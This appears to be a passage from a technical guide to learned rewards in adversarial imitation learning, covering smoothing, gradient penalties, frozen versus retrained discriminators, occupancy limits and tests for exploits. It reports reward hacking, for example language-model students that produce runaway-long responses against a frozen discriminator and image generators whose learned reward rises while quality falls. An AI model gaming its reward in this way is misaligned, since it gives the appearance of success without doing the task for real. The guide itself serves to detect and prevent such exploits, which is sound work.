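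The copy's lead over the parked agent shrinks as smoothing increases, from 21.5 at ε = 10 to 10.8 at 50, 6.0 at 100 and 0.6 at 1,000, and it approaches zero as ε grows. If the learned return is the negative of the divergence, parking counts towards exploitable slack once the margin reaches that lead. Training seldom matches the expert exactly, so debiasing doesn't make a large ε safe.

Zhu and colleagues note that uncorrected costs are still widely used, even though they keep pushing the agent to change after it has matched the expert. The correction adds one transport calculation per run, because the expert's self-cost can be computed once and reused. The guarantee that only a perfect match has zero divergence depends on the ground cost meeting certain conditions, so a learned or unusual cost needs to be checked against them.

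### Limits on the discriminator's slope

A discriminator has no ε, but it can be too sharp in the same way, with a high output at the recorded expert states and a low one everywhere else. A *gradient penalty* discourages this by adding

λ · E[(‖∇D(s, a)‖ − k)²]

to the discriminator's training loss. The gradient ∇D is the slope of the output with respect to the state and action, k is the target slope, usually 1, and λ is the strength of the penalty. In the original version, the algorithm measures the slope at random points on straight lines between expert samples and agent samples. The limit is therefore local and soft: the slope can exceed k elsewhere, or even at those points if the gain in classification is large enough.

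Limiting the slope of D can give near-misses almost as much reward as success. Suppose D is 0.9 when the peg is in the socket, and a near-miss leaves the peg 0.01 away from that position. If the slope is at most 1, D is at least 0.89 for the near-miss. The reward −log(1 − D) is then at least 2.21, which is 96% of the expert's 2.30. Raising the slope limit k would allow a bigger difference, as would rescaling the inputs so that the two positions are farther apart.

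The penalty also limits the slope of D without directly limiting the slope of the reward. Converting D to the reward −log(1 − D) multiplies the slope by 1/(1 − D), which is 10 at D = 0.9 and 100 at D = 0.99, so the reward can still rise steeply where the discriminator is most confident.

Spectral normalisation limits the slope by dividing each layer's weights by the largest factor by which that layer can stretch the distance between two inputs. With the usual activation functions, this caps the slope everywhere, not only at sampled points. *A Large-Scale Study on Regularization and Normalization in GANs* (2018) compared spectral normalisation with the gradient penalty on image generators, which train against a discriminator much as GAIL's policy does. Spectral normalisation improved quality and needed less computation. The gradient penalty could help, but it did not stabilise training, and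 its strength was hard to balance against the rest of the loss.

In imitation learning, *Model Predictive Adversarial Imitation Learning for Planning from Observation* (2025) reports that spectral normalisation of the discriminator appeared to improve stability and performance. Normalising the value network as well made no noticeable difference. The real-robot experiment used a penalty on large weights, which appeared to steady training and make it easier to select a model to deploy.

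### Does adversarial imitation need a smooth reward?

*Lipschitzness is all you need to tame off-policy generative adversarial imitation learning* (Blondé, Strasser and Kalousis, 2022) makes the strongest claim for smoothing. It argues that *off-policy* adversarial imitation works only if the reward is locally Lipschitz, meaning that its slope is limited around the data. An off-policy algorithm learns from stored runs of earlier policies as well as new ones, so it needs far fewer new runs.

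In their explanation, the discriminator overfits and creates narrow peaks in the reward. Off-policy algorithms typically estimate an action's value by adding the immediate reward to their own estimate of the next step's value. A peak in the reward can therefore become a peak in the estimated values, and the policy can then overfit to it. An algorithm that adds up rewards over a whole run is less affected, because one extreme reward makes up only a small part of the total.

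They tested this on six simulated robots, from a balanced double pendulum to Humanoid. Each agent had 10 demonstrations, thinned to every twentieth step, which left about 50 state-action pairs per demonstration. Every experiment ran 16 parallel workers for a fixed 12 or 48 hours, with five base random seeds. All versions used absorbing states, so the sign bias of the reward is an unlikely explanation for the differences:

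- Without a gradient penalty, agents collected almost no true reward.
- Spectral normalisation instead of the penalty helped slightly.
- Adding label smoothing, which replaces the expert's label of 1 with a random number between 0.7 and 1.2, helped considerably more, but these agents still fell far short of the expert.
- With the gradient penalty, agents came close to the expert. Label smoothing then added almost nothing.

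The penalty made a large difference on every robot except the double pendulum, the easiest of the six. A one-sided version, which penalises only slopes above k, worked about as well, so only the upper limit on the slope seems to matter. Two ways of rescaling the estimated returns did not improve on the basic method, and both did significantly worse on Hopper and Walker2d.

The result did not carry over to *on-policy* training, which uses only fresh runs. Agents reached top performance without the penalty on all five robots. They got there sooner without it on Ant and HalfCheetah, but the penalty sped up learning on the other three, most clearly on Humanoid. This pattern fits the proposed mechanism, and it gives designers using an on-policy algorithm less reason to accept the slack that a slope limit creates.

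These experiments test whether an agent can learn at all. An agent that collects almost no true reward because its value estimates are erratic is not exploiting the learned reward. A smooth reward that fixes this problem may still be easy to exploit.

Orsini and colleagues dispute how necessary the penalty is. In their much larger study, explicit regularisation of the discriminator mattered only on Humanoid and harder tasks, and agents did very well on easier tasks without it. Spectral normalisation was the best regulariser overall, but two general-purpose methods often matched it: dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, and weight decay, which keeps the weights small.

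Blondé and colleagues reply that dropout and weight decay also make a network smoother, though less directly. For example, dropout at rate q multiplies the Lipschitz constant of each layer by 1 − q. This is a fair defence of smoothness, but it implies that the designer may not need a gradient penalty to get it. It also does not explain the good results obtained without explicit regularisation.

The studies may disagree partly because they measured different things. Orsini and colleagues report the 95th percentile over many randomly chosen settings, which is roughly what a designer could expect after trying 13 configurations. They also found that the best regulariser depended strongly on the discriminator's learning rate. Blondé and colleagues compared regularisers within one basic configuration. Careful tuning could make an otherwise essential penalty unnecessary.

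A rival explanation is that the reward grows too large. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Gradient Explosion in Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, trained several versions of GAIL 11 times each on three simulated robots. Over 36% of runs with deterministic policies failed, while all runs with stochastic policies succeeded. When a deterministic policy's action differs from the expert's, a well-trained discriminator can tell the two apart with near certainty. As D approaches 1 for the expert's action, the reward, −log(1 − D), grows without limit, and the policy's training updates can become so large that it never recovers.

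One of their stochastic methods was built on soft actor-critic, an off-policy algorithm that learns from stored data, and it did not fail either. So off-policy learning alone is not enough to cause the collapse. But that comparison used a million expert data points, so the mechanism Blondé and colleagues describe could still operate when demonstrations are few.

They clipped the reward at 5, which eliminated most of the failures. The clip takes effect only when D exceeds about 0.993, so it creates little slack. It just stops the agent from earning more by making an already confident discriminator more confident. They also argue that the two-signed conversion, log D − log(1 − D), is safer than −log(1 − D) because it reaches any given reward at a higher D. At a reward of 5, however, the thresholds are 0.99331 and 0.99326, so this can hardly explain any practical difference between the two.

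Orsini and colleagues found that clipping gave −log(1 − D) only small gains. They reported a 95th percentile, which is little affected by most failed runs, so their result may be compatible with a large reduction in failures. Whichever explanation is right, clipping has little downside and is worth using with a deterministic policy.

### The Wasserstein critic's soft constraint

*Wasserstein Adversarial Imitation Learning* makes the slope limit part of the objective. Its critic r gives each state-action pair a reward, and training maximises the expert's average reward minus the agent's. An exact Wasserstein distance would require the reward difference r(y) − r(x) never to exceed the ground cost d(x, y) between an expert pair y and an agent pair x. The method allows a larger difference but subtracts

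(1/4ε) · (r(y) − r(x) − d(x, y))²

whenever the limit is broken. As ε approaches 0, the constraint becomes exact.

In this method a larger ε makes the reward sharper, whereas it makes a transport plan smoother. Suppose the expert is always at one point and the agent is always at another, 0.01 away. Under the exact constraint, the rewards at the two points differ by at most 0.01. Under the soft constraint, the objective is highest when they differ by 0.01 + 2ε, which is 0.21 at ε = 0.1, though a neural network may not produce such a steep step. With a small ε the difference stays close to 0.01, so a near-miss gets almost full reward.

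With Euclidean distance as the ground cost, the method approached the expert's performance on all nine simulated tasks tested, using a single demonstration of about 50 state-action pairs. On Reacher, in which an arm must touch a target, GAIL needed more than 80. The quadratic penalty was more stable and less sensitive to its settings than an exponential version.

The paper also plotted the learned rewards for Humanoid on a flat slice through its 393 state and action dimensions. The critic's reward rose smoothly towards the expert's data. GAIL's discriminator, trained on 25 demonstrations, separated the expert from everything else but gave an almost constant reward elsewhere, so it offered no direction towards the expert's data. Much of such a slice may lie far from any state the robot can reach, so the plot illustrates the difference in smoothness but doesn't show how much of the better performance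 that difference caused.

### Noise as smoothing

*Noise-conditioned Energy-based Annealed Rewards (NEAR)* (Diwan, Urain and colleagues, 2025) smooths the demonstrations themselves by adding random noise to the expert's recorded transitions. It then trains a network to predict the direction from each noisy transition back to the original. The reward is the resulting *energy function*, defined here to be higher closer to the expert's data. More noise spreads the reward over a wider region. Unlike a discriminator, the network finishes training before the policy starts training.

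Too much noise merges separate expert behaviours, just as too large an ε does. In the earlier example with the expert at positions 0 and 10, adding noise with standard deviation σ makes the data denser at 5 than at either of the expert's positions once σ exceeds about 4.5. An exact energy function would then give the parked agent the highest reward. This condition is the same as ε > 41 for the regularised transport cost, with ε = 2σ².

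NEAR therefore starts with the most noise and reduces it in steps, a procedure called *annealing*. At each noise level, it records the average return over the first few policy updates. NEAR moves to the next lower level when the return has risen by a set percentage, and moves back if the return falls by that percentage.

In the published version, however, the network learns a single energy function and divides it by σ, so reducing σ makes the reward steeper without changing which transitions score higher. This approximation may explain why annealing made little difference to walking and running. On the harder task of holding a crane pose, a simulated humanoid's average error in body position was 0.94 with annealing and 1.38 with a fixed noise level, though the fixed-level results varied widely between runs.

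The method also squashes its rewards with tanh((r − r′)/10), where r′ is the highest average reward per step from the last three policy updates. This keeps every reward between −1 and 1, but it favours steady performance, which can reverse the ranking of two runs. Suppose one agent's reward is 30 above r′ in half its steps and 10 below in the rest, while another's is always 5 above. The first agent averages 10 above r′, twice as much as the second, but its squashed reward averages 0.12, compared with 0.46 for the second.

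Diwan and colleagues compared NEAR with Adversarial Motion Priors (AMP), a widely used discriminator method, on humanoid movements from motion-capture recordings. The errors in body position, averaged over five training runs, were:

| Movement | Recordings | NEAR | AMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking | 74 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Running | 26 | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| Left punch | 19 | 0.37 | 0.32 |
| Crane pose | 3 | 0.94 | 0.82 |
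| Mummy-style walk | 1 | 0.66 | 0.41 |
| Spin kick | 1 | 0.78 | 0.58 |

NEAR came closer to matching how smoothly the expert moved on four of the six. It was clearly worse at matching body position when it had only one recording, probably because an energy function has to model the expert's whole distribution, while a discriminator only has to classify. People usually turn to imitation learning when they have only a handful of demonstrations, so this is a serious drawback.

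With annealing, the return often dropped when the noise level changed, especially at the later levels, because some of the agent's transitions fell outside the region where the new reward was informative. Agents trained with annealing also tended to settle on poor behaviour when the recordings contained the same movement in both directions.

### A tuning procedure

1. **Express ε in units of the ground cost.** A tenth of the median cost between pairs of states is a cautious starting point. In the two-position example that would be 5, which leaves the perfect copy far ahead of the parked agent. Use the Sinkhorn divergence if ε has to be larger.

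2. **Check that copies outrank near-misses.** Score a demonstration that played no part in building the reward as if it were an agent's run. Then score runs that almost succeed, such as a peg resting just outside the socket, and a run that stays at the expert's average position. Use the reward the agent will actually receive, after any squashing or clipping. Reduce the smoothing until the copy leads every near-miss by more than the amount by which training usually falls short of the expert. For a discriminator, the equivalent adjustment is to allow a steeper slope.

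3. **Check that early progress earns more.** Score runs from an untrained policy and from a few partly trained ones. If they all receive nearly the same reward despite clear differences in progress, the reward is too sharp to guide the agent, and it needs more smoothing.

4. **Anneal if no single setting passes both checks.** Start with a setting that guides early progress and finish with one that separates copies from near-misses. For the peg, τ could fall from 100 to 10 and then to 1, where resting 1 cm short earns only 37% of the full reward. Lower the smoothing when the return has clearly improved, and go back a step if performance collapses. Returns at different settings are not comparable, so measure progress throughout with one fixed, lightly smoothed cost. An agent that has learned to park should start to move once the smoothing falls far enough. In the two-position example, with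 the KL term included, this happens when ε drops below 50.

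## Fixed rewards, retrained rewards and limits on the policy

Smoothing shapes the learned reward near the demonstrations. Farther away, the designer has no data to check the reward against, and if the reward there is too high, training pushes the policy toward it. The designer can correct the reward as the policy trains, restrict where the policy can go, or do both.

### Why training finds the errors

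A learned reward is the true reward plus an error, which can be small on the demonstrations and large elsewhere. Training the policy to maximise this sum favours behaviours whose error is large and positive.

Suppose the expert's behaviour is worth 1 and every unfamiliar behaviour is worth 0. The learned reward is correct for the expert's behaviour, but for each unfamiliar one it has an independent, normally distributed error with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.5. With 10 unfamiliar behaviours to choose from, there is a 21% chance that at least one scores higher than the expert's. With 1,000, this is practically certain, although the average error is still zero. A wider search is therefore more likely to select a behaviour worth 0 over the expert's.

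The same thing happens when the error is confined to one place. Suppose the learned reward is 5 too high in a room where the expert spends 1% of its time, and correct everywhere else. The error averages 0.05 per step for the expert and 2.5 per step for a policy that spends half its time in the room. At γ = 0.99, the difference of 2.45 per step adds 245 to the learned return and nothing to the true return.

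### A bound on the added error

The *chi-squared divergence* measures how far a policy has moved from the expert, with extra weight on states and actions that the expert rarely visits:

χ²(ρ_π ‖ ρ_E) = Σ (ρ_π − ρ_E)² / ρ_E.

It limits how much the average error can grow. Let e be the error at each state-action pair.

1. The added error is Σ (ρ_π − ρ_E) · e.
2. Both occupancy measures add up to one, so subtracting the expert's average error from e leaves this sum unchanged.
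3. Dividing the first factor by √ρ_E, multiplying the second by it and applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

added error ≤ √χ² · σ_E(e),

where σ_E(e) is the standard deviation of the error over the expert's time.

In the example, σ_E(e) is 5 · √(0.01 × 0.99), or about 0.50. If the policy divides the rest of its time as the expert does, χ² is 0.49²/0.0099, or about 24.3. The bound is then 2.45, which is exactly the error the policy adds. If training holds χ² to 1, the added error is at most 0.50, because the policy can spend no more than about 11% of its time in the room. To keep the added error below 0.1, the designer would have to hold χ² to about 0.04.

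The Kullback–Leibler divergence is much less sensitive to rare states than χ². It is 1.6 for the policy that spends half its time in the room. If the expert spent 0.01% of its time there instead of 1%, the Kullback–Leibler divergence would rise to 3.9, while χ² would rise from 24 to about 2,500. A penalty that grows quickly in rarely visited states is useful because designers have the least data about them.

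The χ² divergence is infinite for any policy that visits a state the expert never visits. With camera images or joint angles, no two runs share exactly the same states, so the designer has to estimate the divergence. A discriminator can do this, since (1 − D)/D estimates ρ_π/ρ_E when D is high for the expert. The limit then has the discriminator's weaknesses, including its tendency to rely on irrelevant features.

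### What retraining changes

A fixed reward stays as it was when the policy started training on it. A retrained reward, such as GAIL's discriminator, keeps learning from the policy's own behaviour. The room shows the difference. Suppose a cloned policy spends 0.1% of its time there, and a perfectly trained discriminator compares the clone with the expert. With −log(1 − D) as the reward, retraining the discriminator on later policies gives:

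| Agent's share of time in the room | Reward in the room | Reward elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (the clone) | 2.40 | 0.69 |
| 50% | 0.02 | 1.09 |
| 0% | unlimited | 0.69 |
| 1% (same as the expert) | 0.69 | 0.69 |

If the designer freezes the discriminator after the first row, the agent does best by spending all its time in the room. If the discriminator keeps training, the agent's visits become negative examples, and the room is almost worthless once the agent spends half its time there.

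The third row shows the risk of an agent reacting by abandoning the room. The next discriminator then has only expert examples from the room, so the room becomes attractive again and the agent may return. Small policy updates and keeping old negative examples both reduce this cycling. If half the negatives come from the period when the agent spent 50% of its time in the room and half from the period when it spent none, the reward there is only 0.04. But the agent then has no reason to visit the room at all, while the expert spends 1% of its time there.

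### Frozen and retrained discriminators in language models

Until recently, most evidence on whether to freeze or retrain a learned reward came from simulated robots. Since 2025, researchers have also trained language and image models on rewards learned from demonstrations, and two groups have compared the two approaches directly.

In *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Chi, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained small "student" models to imitate GPT-5-Chat from about 200,000 of its responses. A discriminator scores whole responses and learns to rate GPT-5-Chat's response above the student's for the same prompt. The student then trains to raise the scores of its own responses.

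For the frozen version, the researchers fine-tuned a student on the teacher's responses, then trained a discriminator on that student's output for two epochs (passes through the data) and stopped updating it. After about 300 steps of training on this fixed reward, the student produced responses of up to 1,300 tokens (word fragments), while the teacher's responses averaged 329 on the main test set. With a retrained discriminator, training stayed stable for thousands of steps, and the researchers saw no sign of reward hacking.

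The researchers describe only one symptom, longer responses, and the retrained students also became somewhat wordier. The average response grew from 345 to 414 tokens for the 7-billion-parameter student and from 322 to 439 for the 14-billion-parameter student, both well above the teacher's average. The researchers chose which saved version of each student to report partly by whether its responses were an acceptable length, which would screen out the worst cases. Retraining clearly prevented the runaway growth, but these results can't rule out a milder exploit.

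The students did improve by other measures. In almost all comparisons with the original model and with one fine-tuned directly on the teacher's responses, human annotators preferred the adversarially trained student's response more than half the time and the other model's less than 30% of the time. The balance between the student and the discriminator mattered. Making the discriminator two or more times larger didn't help, and skipping its warm-up left the 7-billion-parameter student slightly below the fine-tuned one.

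### Frozen and retrained discriminators in image models

In *FAIL*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) made the same comparison for FLUX, an image generator. Their demonstrations were 13,000 images from a stronger model, one per prompt. For the fixed reward, they trained a model of the same design as their discriminator to prefer the stronger model's images to FLUX's, then froze it.

They updated the generator in two ways. The gradient method computes how each image would have to change to score higher, then adjusts the generator to produce that change. The score-only method makes high-scoring images more likely. UniGen-Bench and DPG-Bench measure how well images follow their prompts, and HPSv3 is a model that predicts human preferences.

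| Training | Steps | UniGen-Bench | DPG-Bench | HPSv3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the expert's images | – | 58.22 | 80.34 | 9.28 |
| Frozen reward, gradient | 50 | 59.76 | 81.65 | 10.18 |
| Frozen reward, gradient | 400 | 57.97 | 80.35 | 8.90 |
| Frozen reward, score only | 50 | 55.81 | 78.68 | 8.03 |
| Retrained discriminator, gradient | 400 | 62.17 | 84.14 | 10.82 |
| Retrained discriminator, gradient | 800 | 63.38 | 84.55 | 11.17 |
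| Retrained discriminator, score only | 400 | 64.75 | 84.59 | 11.41 |

When the reward model was frozen, the learned reward kept rising while the benchmark scores fell, the usual pattern of reward hacking. The gradient method helped somewhat after 50 steps, but the benefit was gone by 400. Ma and colleagues conclude that a reward model trained on so few images was too weak to guide the generator for long.

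Retraining did not prevent collapse in every run. The score-only method did best at 400 steps but collapsed after about 450, while the gradient method was still improving at 2,000. An extra restriction based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence let the score-only method reach 800 steps without collapsing. The comparison may overstate the benefit of retraining, because the paper's method includes the expert's images in each policy update as if the generator had produced them perfectly. That alone would hold the generator close to the demonstrations.

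They also used the retrained discriminator to limit the damage from training on a different reward, HPSv3, which was learned from human preferences instead of demonstrations and kept frozen while the generator trained on it. Under the gradient method, training on HPSv3 alone gave scores of 58.50 on UniGen-Bench and 12.21 on HPSv3. Adding the discriminator raised these to 60.88 and 12.94. Under the score-only method, adding it raised the UniGen-Bench score from 61.27 to 64.27 but lowered the HPSv3 score from 12.56 to 11.75. Under both methods, the discriminator alone still gave the best UniGen-Bench score, so adding it to HPSv3 reduced the damage but did not eliminate it.

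### Cycling and memory

Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025), in *Escaping the Verifier*, used expert answers to train language models to reason, without a program to check whether an answer is right. The same model acts as both policy and critic. The policy writes an answer, then the critic is shown that answer and the expert's and either picks out the expert's or declares a tie.

Letting the critic declare a tie keeps the policy's reward steady when the two answers are hard to tell apart. Without ties, the policy would receive 0 or 1 almost at random once its answers were as good as the expert's. In the mathematics experiments, the critic earns 1 for a correct choice, 0 for a wrong one and 0.55 for a tie, so a tie is its better option unless it is more than 55% sure. The policy earns 1 if the critic mistakes its answer for the expert's and 0.6 for a tie.

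Half of the critic's training examples come from a store of all past answers. When Cai and colleagues removed the store, the critic's reward fluctuated severely after about 300 steps. They infer that the policy was cycling through exploits that the critic no longer detected. Eventually the critic defaulted to ties, which gave the policy nothing to learn from. Removing the store lowered the smallest model's accuracy on mathematics problems from 41.3% to 35.4%, about the same as fine-tuning on the expert's answers (35.7%). The store therefore accounted for most or all of the method's advantage over fine-tuning on this task.

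The store did not remove all instability. When the researchers trained the model to write poems, the rewards still oscillated, although quality rose overall. The researchers leave open whether the swings were harmful or reflected the many acceptable ways to write a poem.

*Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues, 2026) tested a smaller store in Chi and colleagues' set-up. Half of each batch of discriminator training data came from recent student responses instead of current ones, while the total amount of discriminator training stayed the same. This improved average results by 1.0 to 2.0 percentage points across two students, three automatic judges and four benchmarks. The discriminator's accuracy on fresh responses fell below chance once, compared with six times without the store.

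Their theory also explains when keeping old responses can make the reward less accurate. Old responses reduce the reward's variance, but they also bias it because they came from earlier versions of the policy. Keeping them improves accuracy only if the reduction in variance exceeds the square of the added bias. This favours keeping only recent responses when the policy is changing quickly, although keeping all of them gives better protection against a policy that returns to its earliest tricks.

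### A balanced discriminator is a poor reward

A retrained reward has a further drawback, which is that the designer may have nothing useful to keep at the end. The paper on persistent negatives proves that the ideal score for a response is

log(teacher's probability / student's probability),

plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. The score therefore shows what the teacher does more often than this particular student. If the student matches the teacher exactly, every response to a prompt gets the same score, and a new student trained on that score would learn nothing.

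The score can also mislead before the student matches the teacher. Suppose the teacher uses a bulleted list in half its responses and the student uses one in 90%. The ideal score is log(0.5/0.9), or −0.59, for using a list and log(0.5/0.1), or 1.61, for not using one. These scores are a useful correction for the current student, but a new student trained on the frozen score would stop using lists altogether.

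Real discriminators do not reach this ideal, and some stay useful for limited purposes. Cai and colleagues' critic returned a tie about 70% of the time, but using it to pick the best of 16 answers from the finished policy in a knockout tournament still raised accuracy from 41.6% to 53.6% for the smallest model and from 57.8% to 68.4% for the largest. Choosing among 16 answers optimizes against a reward far less than thousands of training steps do, so this result doesn't show that the critic would be safe to train on.

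A designer who needs a reward to reuse later, such as for training a second robot, should therefore not simply save the last discriminator. A fixed reward built from the demonstrations is easier to reuse and inspect, but it needs one of the limits on the policy described below.

### Staying near a cloned policy

The most common limit adds a penalty for choosing actions that a cloned policy, or another reference, would rarely choose. If the penalty is β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the reference, the best policy for a single decision is

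π(a) ∝ π_ref(a) · exp(r(a)/β).

Suppose the clone chooses an exploit 1% of the time and the learned reward overrates it by 5, with no other differences in reward. With a penalty weight of β = 1, the best policy chooses the exploit 60% of the time. With β = 5, it chooses it only 2.7% of the time. However, the penalty also limits real improvements. If the clone chooses a better action 1% of the time and that action is worth 1 more than the others, the best policy with β = 5 chooses it only 1.2% of the time. When the expert is imperfect, a penalty strong enough to stop the policy from exploiting large reward errors also preserves most of the expert's mistakes.

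Designers often choose a very weak penalty. Chi and colleagues set β to 0.001, as did Cai and colleagues. At that strength, a reward difference of 0.01 would raise an action's probability from 1% to 99.6% if training continued until the policy was optimal. This estimate is rough, because Chi and colleagues also rescale the rewards within each group of responses. Still, the penalty is probably not what kept their retrained runs stable, and their frozen discriminator was apparently hacked under the same penalty.

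### Limiting occupancy instead of actions

A limit on actions can miss large changes in where the agent ends up. Suppose the room with the overestimated reward lies off a corridor, and an agent that enters it never leaves. With γ = 0.99, an expert that goes through the door on 0.01% of its steps in the corridor spends about 1% of its discounted time in the room. An agent that goes through on 1% of those steps spends about half its discounted time there. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two is about 0.04 for their actions in the corridor and about 1.6 for their occupancy measures. An action limit tight enough to prevent this would also forbid many harmless changes.

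*Correlated Proxies* therefore recommends penalising the chi-squared divergence between occupancy measures. The paper proves that this can guarantee an improvement in true reward, as long as the learned reward correlates with the true one on the reference policy's behaviour. The same inequality as before shows why. Scale both rewards to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 over the reference policy's time, and let c > 0 be their correlation. The learned reward is then c times the true reward plus √(1 − c²) times an unrelated part. A policy can raise the average of the unrelated part by at most √χ², so

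true gain ≥ [learned gain − √((1 − c²) · χ²)] / c.

With a correlation of 0.9 and χ² = 1, a learned gain of 0.8 guarantees a true gain of at least 0.40. If the policy moves further away, to χ² = 25, even a learned gain of 2 guarantees nothing. To estimate the correlation, the designer needs some true reward values, which many imitation projects lack.

The paper's experiments estimated the divergence with a discriminator in several environments known for reward hacking. Limiting occupancy gave better true performance than limiting actions in all of them. The chi-squared version was less sensitive to the strength of the penalty than the Kullback–Leibler version, and it often reached a higher true reward. These results support the argument about occupancy, though the evidence is indirect for rewards learned from demonstrations. The distinction between limiting occupancy and limiting actions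 disappears when a language model's whole response counts as one action, because the model then has no effect on the prompts.

The limit restricts real improvement just as it restricts reward hacking. If the best work happens in the room but the expert spends only 1% of its time there, a limit of χ² = 1 still keeps the agent to about 11%. If being there is truly worth 1 more per step, the agent can gain at most 0.10 per step out of a possible 0.99.

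### Estimating the support

Another approach gives less reward outside the support, the region that the demonstrations cover. Support-weighted adversarial imitation learning (SAIL), proposed in 2020, multiplies the discriminator's reward by a confidence score between 0 and 1. To calculate the score, SAIL trains a neural network on the expert's state-action pairs to predict the output of another network, whose weights are random and fixed. The predictions are usually accurate on similar pairs and poor on unfamiliar ones, so a large prediction error gives a low confidence score.

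Suppose an exploit outside the demonstrations has a discriminator reward of 2.40 and ordinary expert behaviour has 0.69. Multiplying these by confidence scores of 0.1 and 0.9 gives 0.24 and 0.62, so the exploit no longer earns the higher reward. As with the positive-unlabelled mask, this works only if the original reward is never negative.

Support estimation does not help with the room, because the expert goes there. With a confidence score of 0.9 everywhere the expert has been, the room's reward under the frozen discriminator is 2.16, still far more than the 0.62 available elsewhere. A support score depends on whether the expert visited a state, while an occupancy limit also depends on how often.

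Low confidence scores also flatten the reward away from the demonstrations, so an agent that has drifted there gets little guidance back. If the expert is imperfect, the agent receives little reward for better methods the expert never tried, and any mistakes in the demonstrations get full confidence.

### Planning for several plausible rewards

*Inverse Reward Design*, a 2017 paper by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, treats a reward as evidence of what the designer wants instead of as the objective itself. This evidence is reliable only in the kinds of situation the designer had in mind. The agent therefore keeps several rewards that fit the evidence equally well and plans cautiously where they disagree. The same idea applies to demonstrations, which are also consistent with many rewards.

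Suppose a delivery robot has only seen demonstrations on dry ground, and each step costs 1. One route takes 8 steps on dry ground. Another takes 4 steps but crosses a puddle, which never appeared in the demonstrations. Three candidate rewards fit the recordings:

| Value of crossing the puddle | Dry route | Puddle route |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | −8 | −3 |
| 0 | −8 | −4 |
| −10 | −8 | −14 |

A robot that averages over the candidates expects −7 from the puddle and goes through it, while one that plans for the worst case takes the dry route. If puddles are harmless, the second robot takes 4 unnecessary steps on every delivery.

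Adversarial imitation is an extreme form of the same caution. Xu and colleagues write its objective as

max over π, min over r, of [V_r(π) − V_r(E)],

where V_r is the return under reward r and E is the expert. At each stage the discriminator selects the reward under which the agent compares worst with the expert. If the possible rewards include a constant one, the minimum can never be above zero, and an agent reaches zero by copying the expert. A policy that outperforms the expert on the true reward therefore gains nothing.

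A narrower set of candidate rewards lets the policy improve on the demonstrations. In the delivery example, every candidate gives a higher reward for fewer steps, so the robot can safely take a shorter dry route than any it was shown. However, the set can't protect against problems that every candidate leaves out.

### Learning constraints from what the expert avoids

Sometimes the designer can write down most of the task but not everything the agent must avoid. *Inverse constrained reinforcement learning* starts from a stated reward and looks for high-reward behaviour that the expert avoids.

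Suppose the stated reward is −1 per step, and the expert always takes 12 steps around a rug instead of 8 steps across it. If the expert were free to cross and chose each route with a probability proportional to the exponential of its return, it would go around only 1.8% of the time. The probability of it going around in all three recordings would then be about 0.000006, so a rule against crossing the rug explains the recordings much better.

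A learned constraint has an advantage over a penalty because the agent cannot trade it off against the reward. If crossing the rug is forbidden, the agent must avoid it whether the reward overestimates crossing by 5 or by 500. But the method finds a constraint only where the expert passes up a higher stated reward to obey it. If the rug lay far from every efficient route, the recordings would contain no evidence about it, and the agent could cross it if the furniture were later moved.

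The method is particularly sensitive to a flawed expert. An expert who doesn't know about the shortcut looks the same as one who avoids it on purpose, so the method infers a false constraint that adds 4 steps to each of the agent's trips. An expert who sometimes crosses the rug carelessly can hide a real constraint. If the designer learns the stated reward from the same recordings, the data can't show whether the detour reflects a constraint or a dislike of the rug.

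### Pretraining the reward with the policy

Many designers start adversarial training from a cloned policy, but this alone brings little benefit, and the policy often gets worse at first. Xu and colleagues trace this to the reward, which still starts at random. Part of their bound on the final shortfall is

(1/K) · {[V(E) − V(π₁)] − [V₁(E) − V₁(π₁)]},

where K is the number of training rounds, π₁ is the clone, V is the true return and V₁ is the return under the initial reward. Suppose the clone falls 10 short of the expert, but a random initial reward happens to rate it 20 higher. The expression in braces is then 30, which contributes 3 to the bound after 10 rounds and 0.3 after 100. A better clone does not remove this error.

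Their method, CoPT-AIL, uses the logarithm of the clone's action probabilities as the initial reward. This works because they assume an expert that chooses actions with probabilities proportional to the exponential of their value. For such an expert,

log π_E(a | s) = r(s, a) − V(s) + the expected value of V at the next state,

where V(s) is now the value of being in state s. The right-hand side is the true reward shaped with V as the potential, so training on it is as safe as training on the true reward while the environment stays the same. One round of cloning supplies both the starting policy and the starting reward.

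They tested CoPT-AIL on eight simulated control tasks with three random seeds. It learned at least as quickly as the earlier adversarial methods on every task, and reached near-expert performance with much less practice on four of them. Starting with only a cloned policy was about as slow as starting from scratch, and was unstable on two tasks. The experiments measured speed and performance, so they do not show whether the method reduces exploitation. It may do so early in training, when a random reward would otherwise lead the policy away from the demonstrations.

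The starting reward has several weaknesses. The clone's probabilities are unreliable in states the expert never visited. The theoretical guarantee therefore includes the largest ratio, across all states, of the clone's time in a state to the expert's, which is infinite if the clone reaches a state that the expert never does. With discrete actions, the logarithm of a probability is never positive, so the starting reward has a termination bias where episode lengths vary. The reward also includes the expert's habits. If a driver brakes late 90% of the time, late braking starts with a reward 2.2 higher than early braking, even if early braking is safer.

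### Choosing a combination

A store of past behaviour is the best-supported addition to a retrained reward. It should hold recent examples while the policy is changing quickly and a wider range once progress slows. For a fixed reward, an occupancy limit gives broader protection than an action penalty or a support score, because it covers both states the expert never visits and those the expert rarely visits.

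The designer should estimate the limit from different information than the reward uses. If both use image features that barely register a block, the limit won't detect that the agent has left the block behind. A limit based on the block's measured position can detect this, even if the reward still uses camera images.

When the expert is imperfect, the designer has to decide where the agent may depart from the demonstrations. Loosening the limit across the whole task allows exploits as well as improvements. A safer option is to add demonstrations from someone who is better at the part the expert does poorly, so that the agent is kept close to better behavior. Another is to specify a reward for the part that is easy to measure, such as speed, and keep the limit on everything else.

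## Testing a learned reward for exploits

Limiting the policy removes some exploits but doesn't show whether any remain. To find out, a designer can score examples of bad behaviour with the learned reward before training, then train new agents to look for exploits, and then monitor the main training run. This order starts with the test that needs the fewest resources.

### Score deliberately bad runs

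The first test needs only the learned reward and a demonstration. The designer makes six bad versions of the demonstration and computes the learned return of each:

1. **Reversed:** the same frames, played backwards.
2. **Stalled:** a correct start, then no movement until time runs out.
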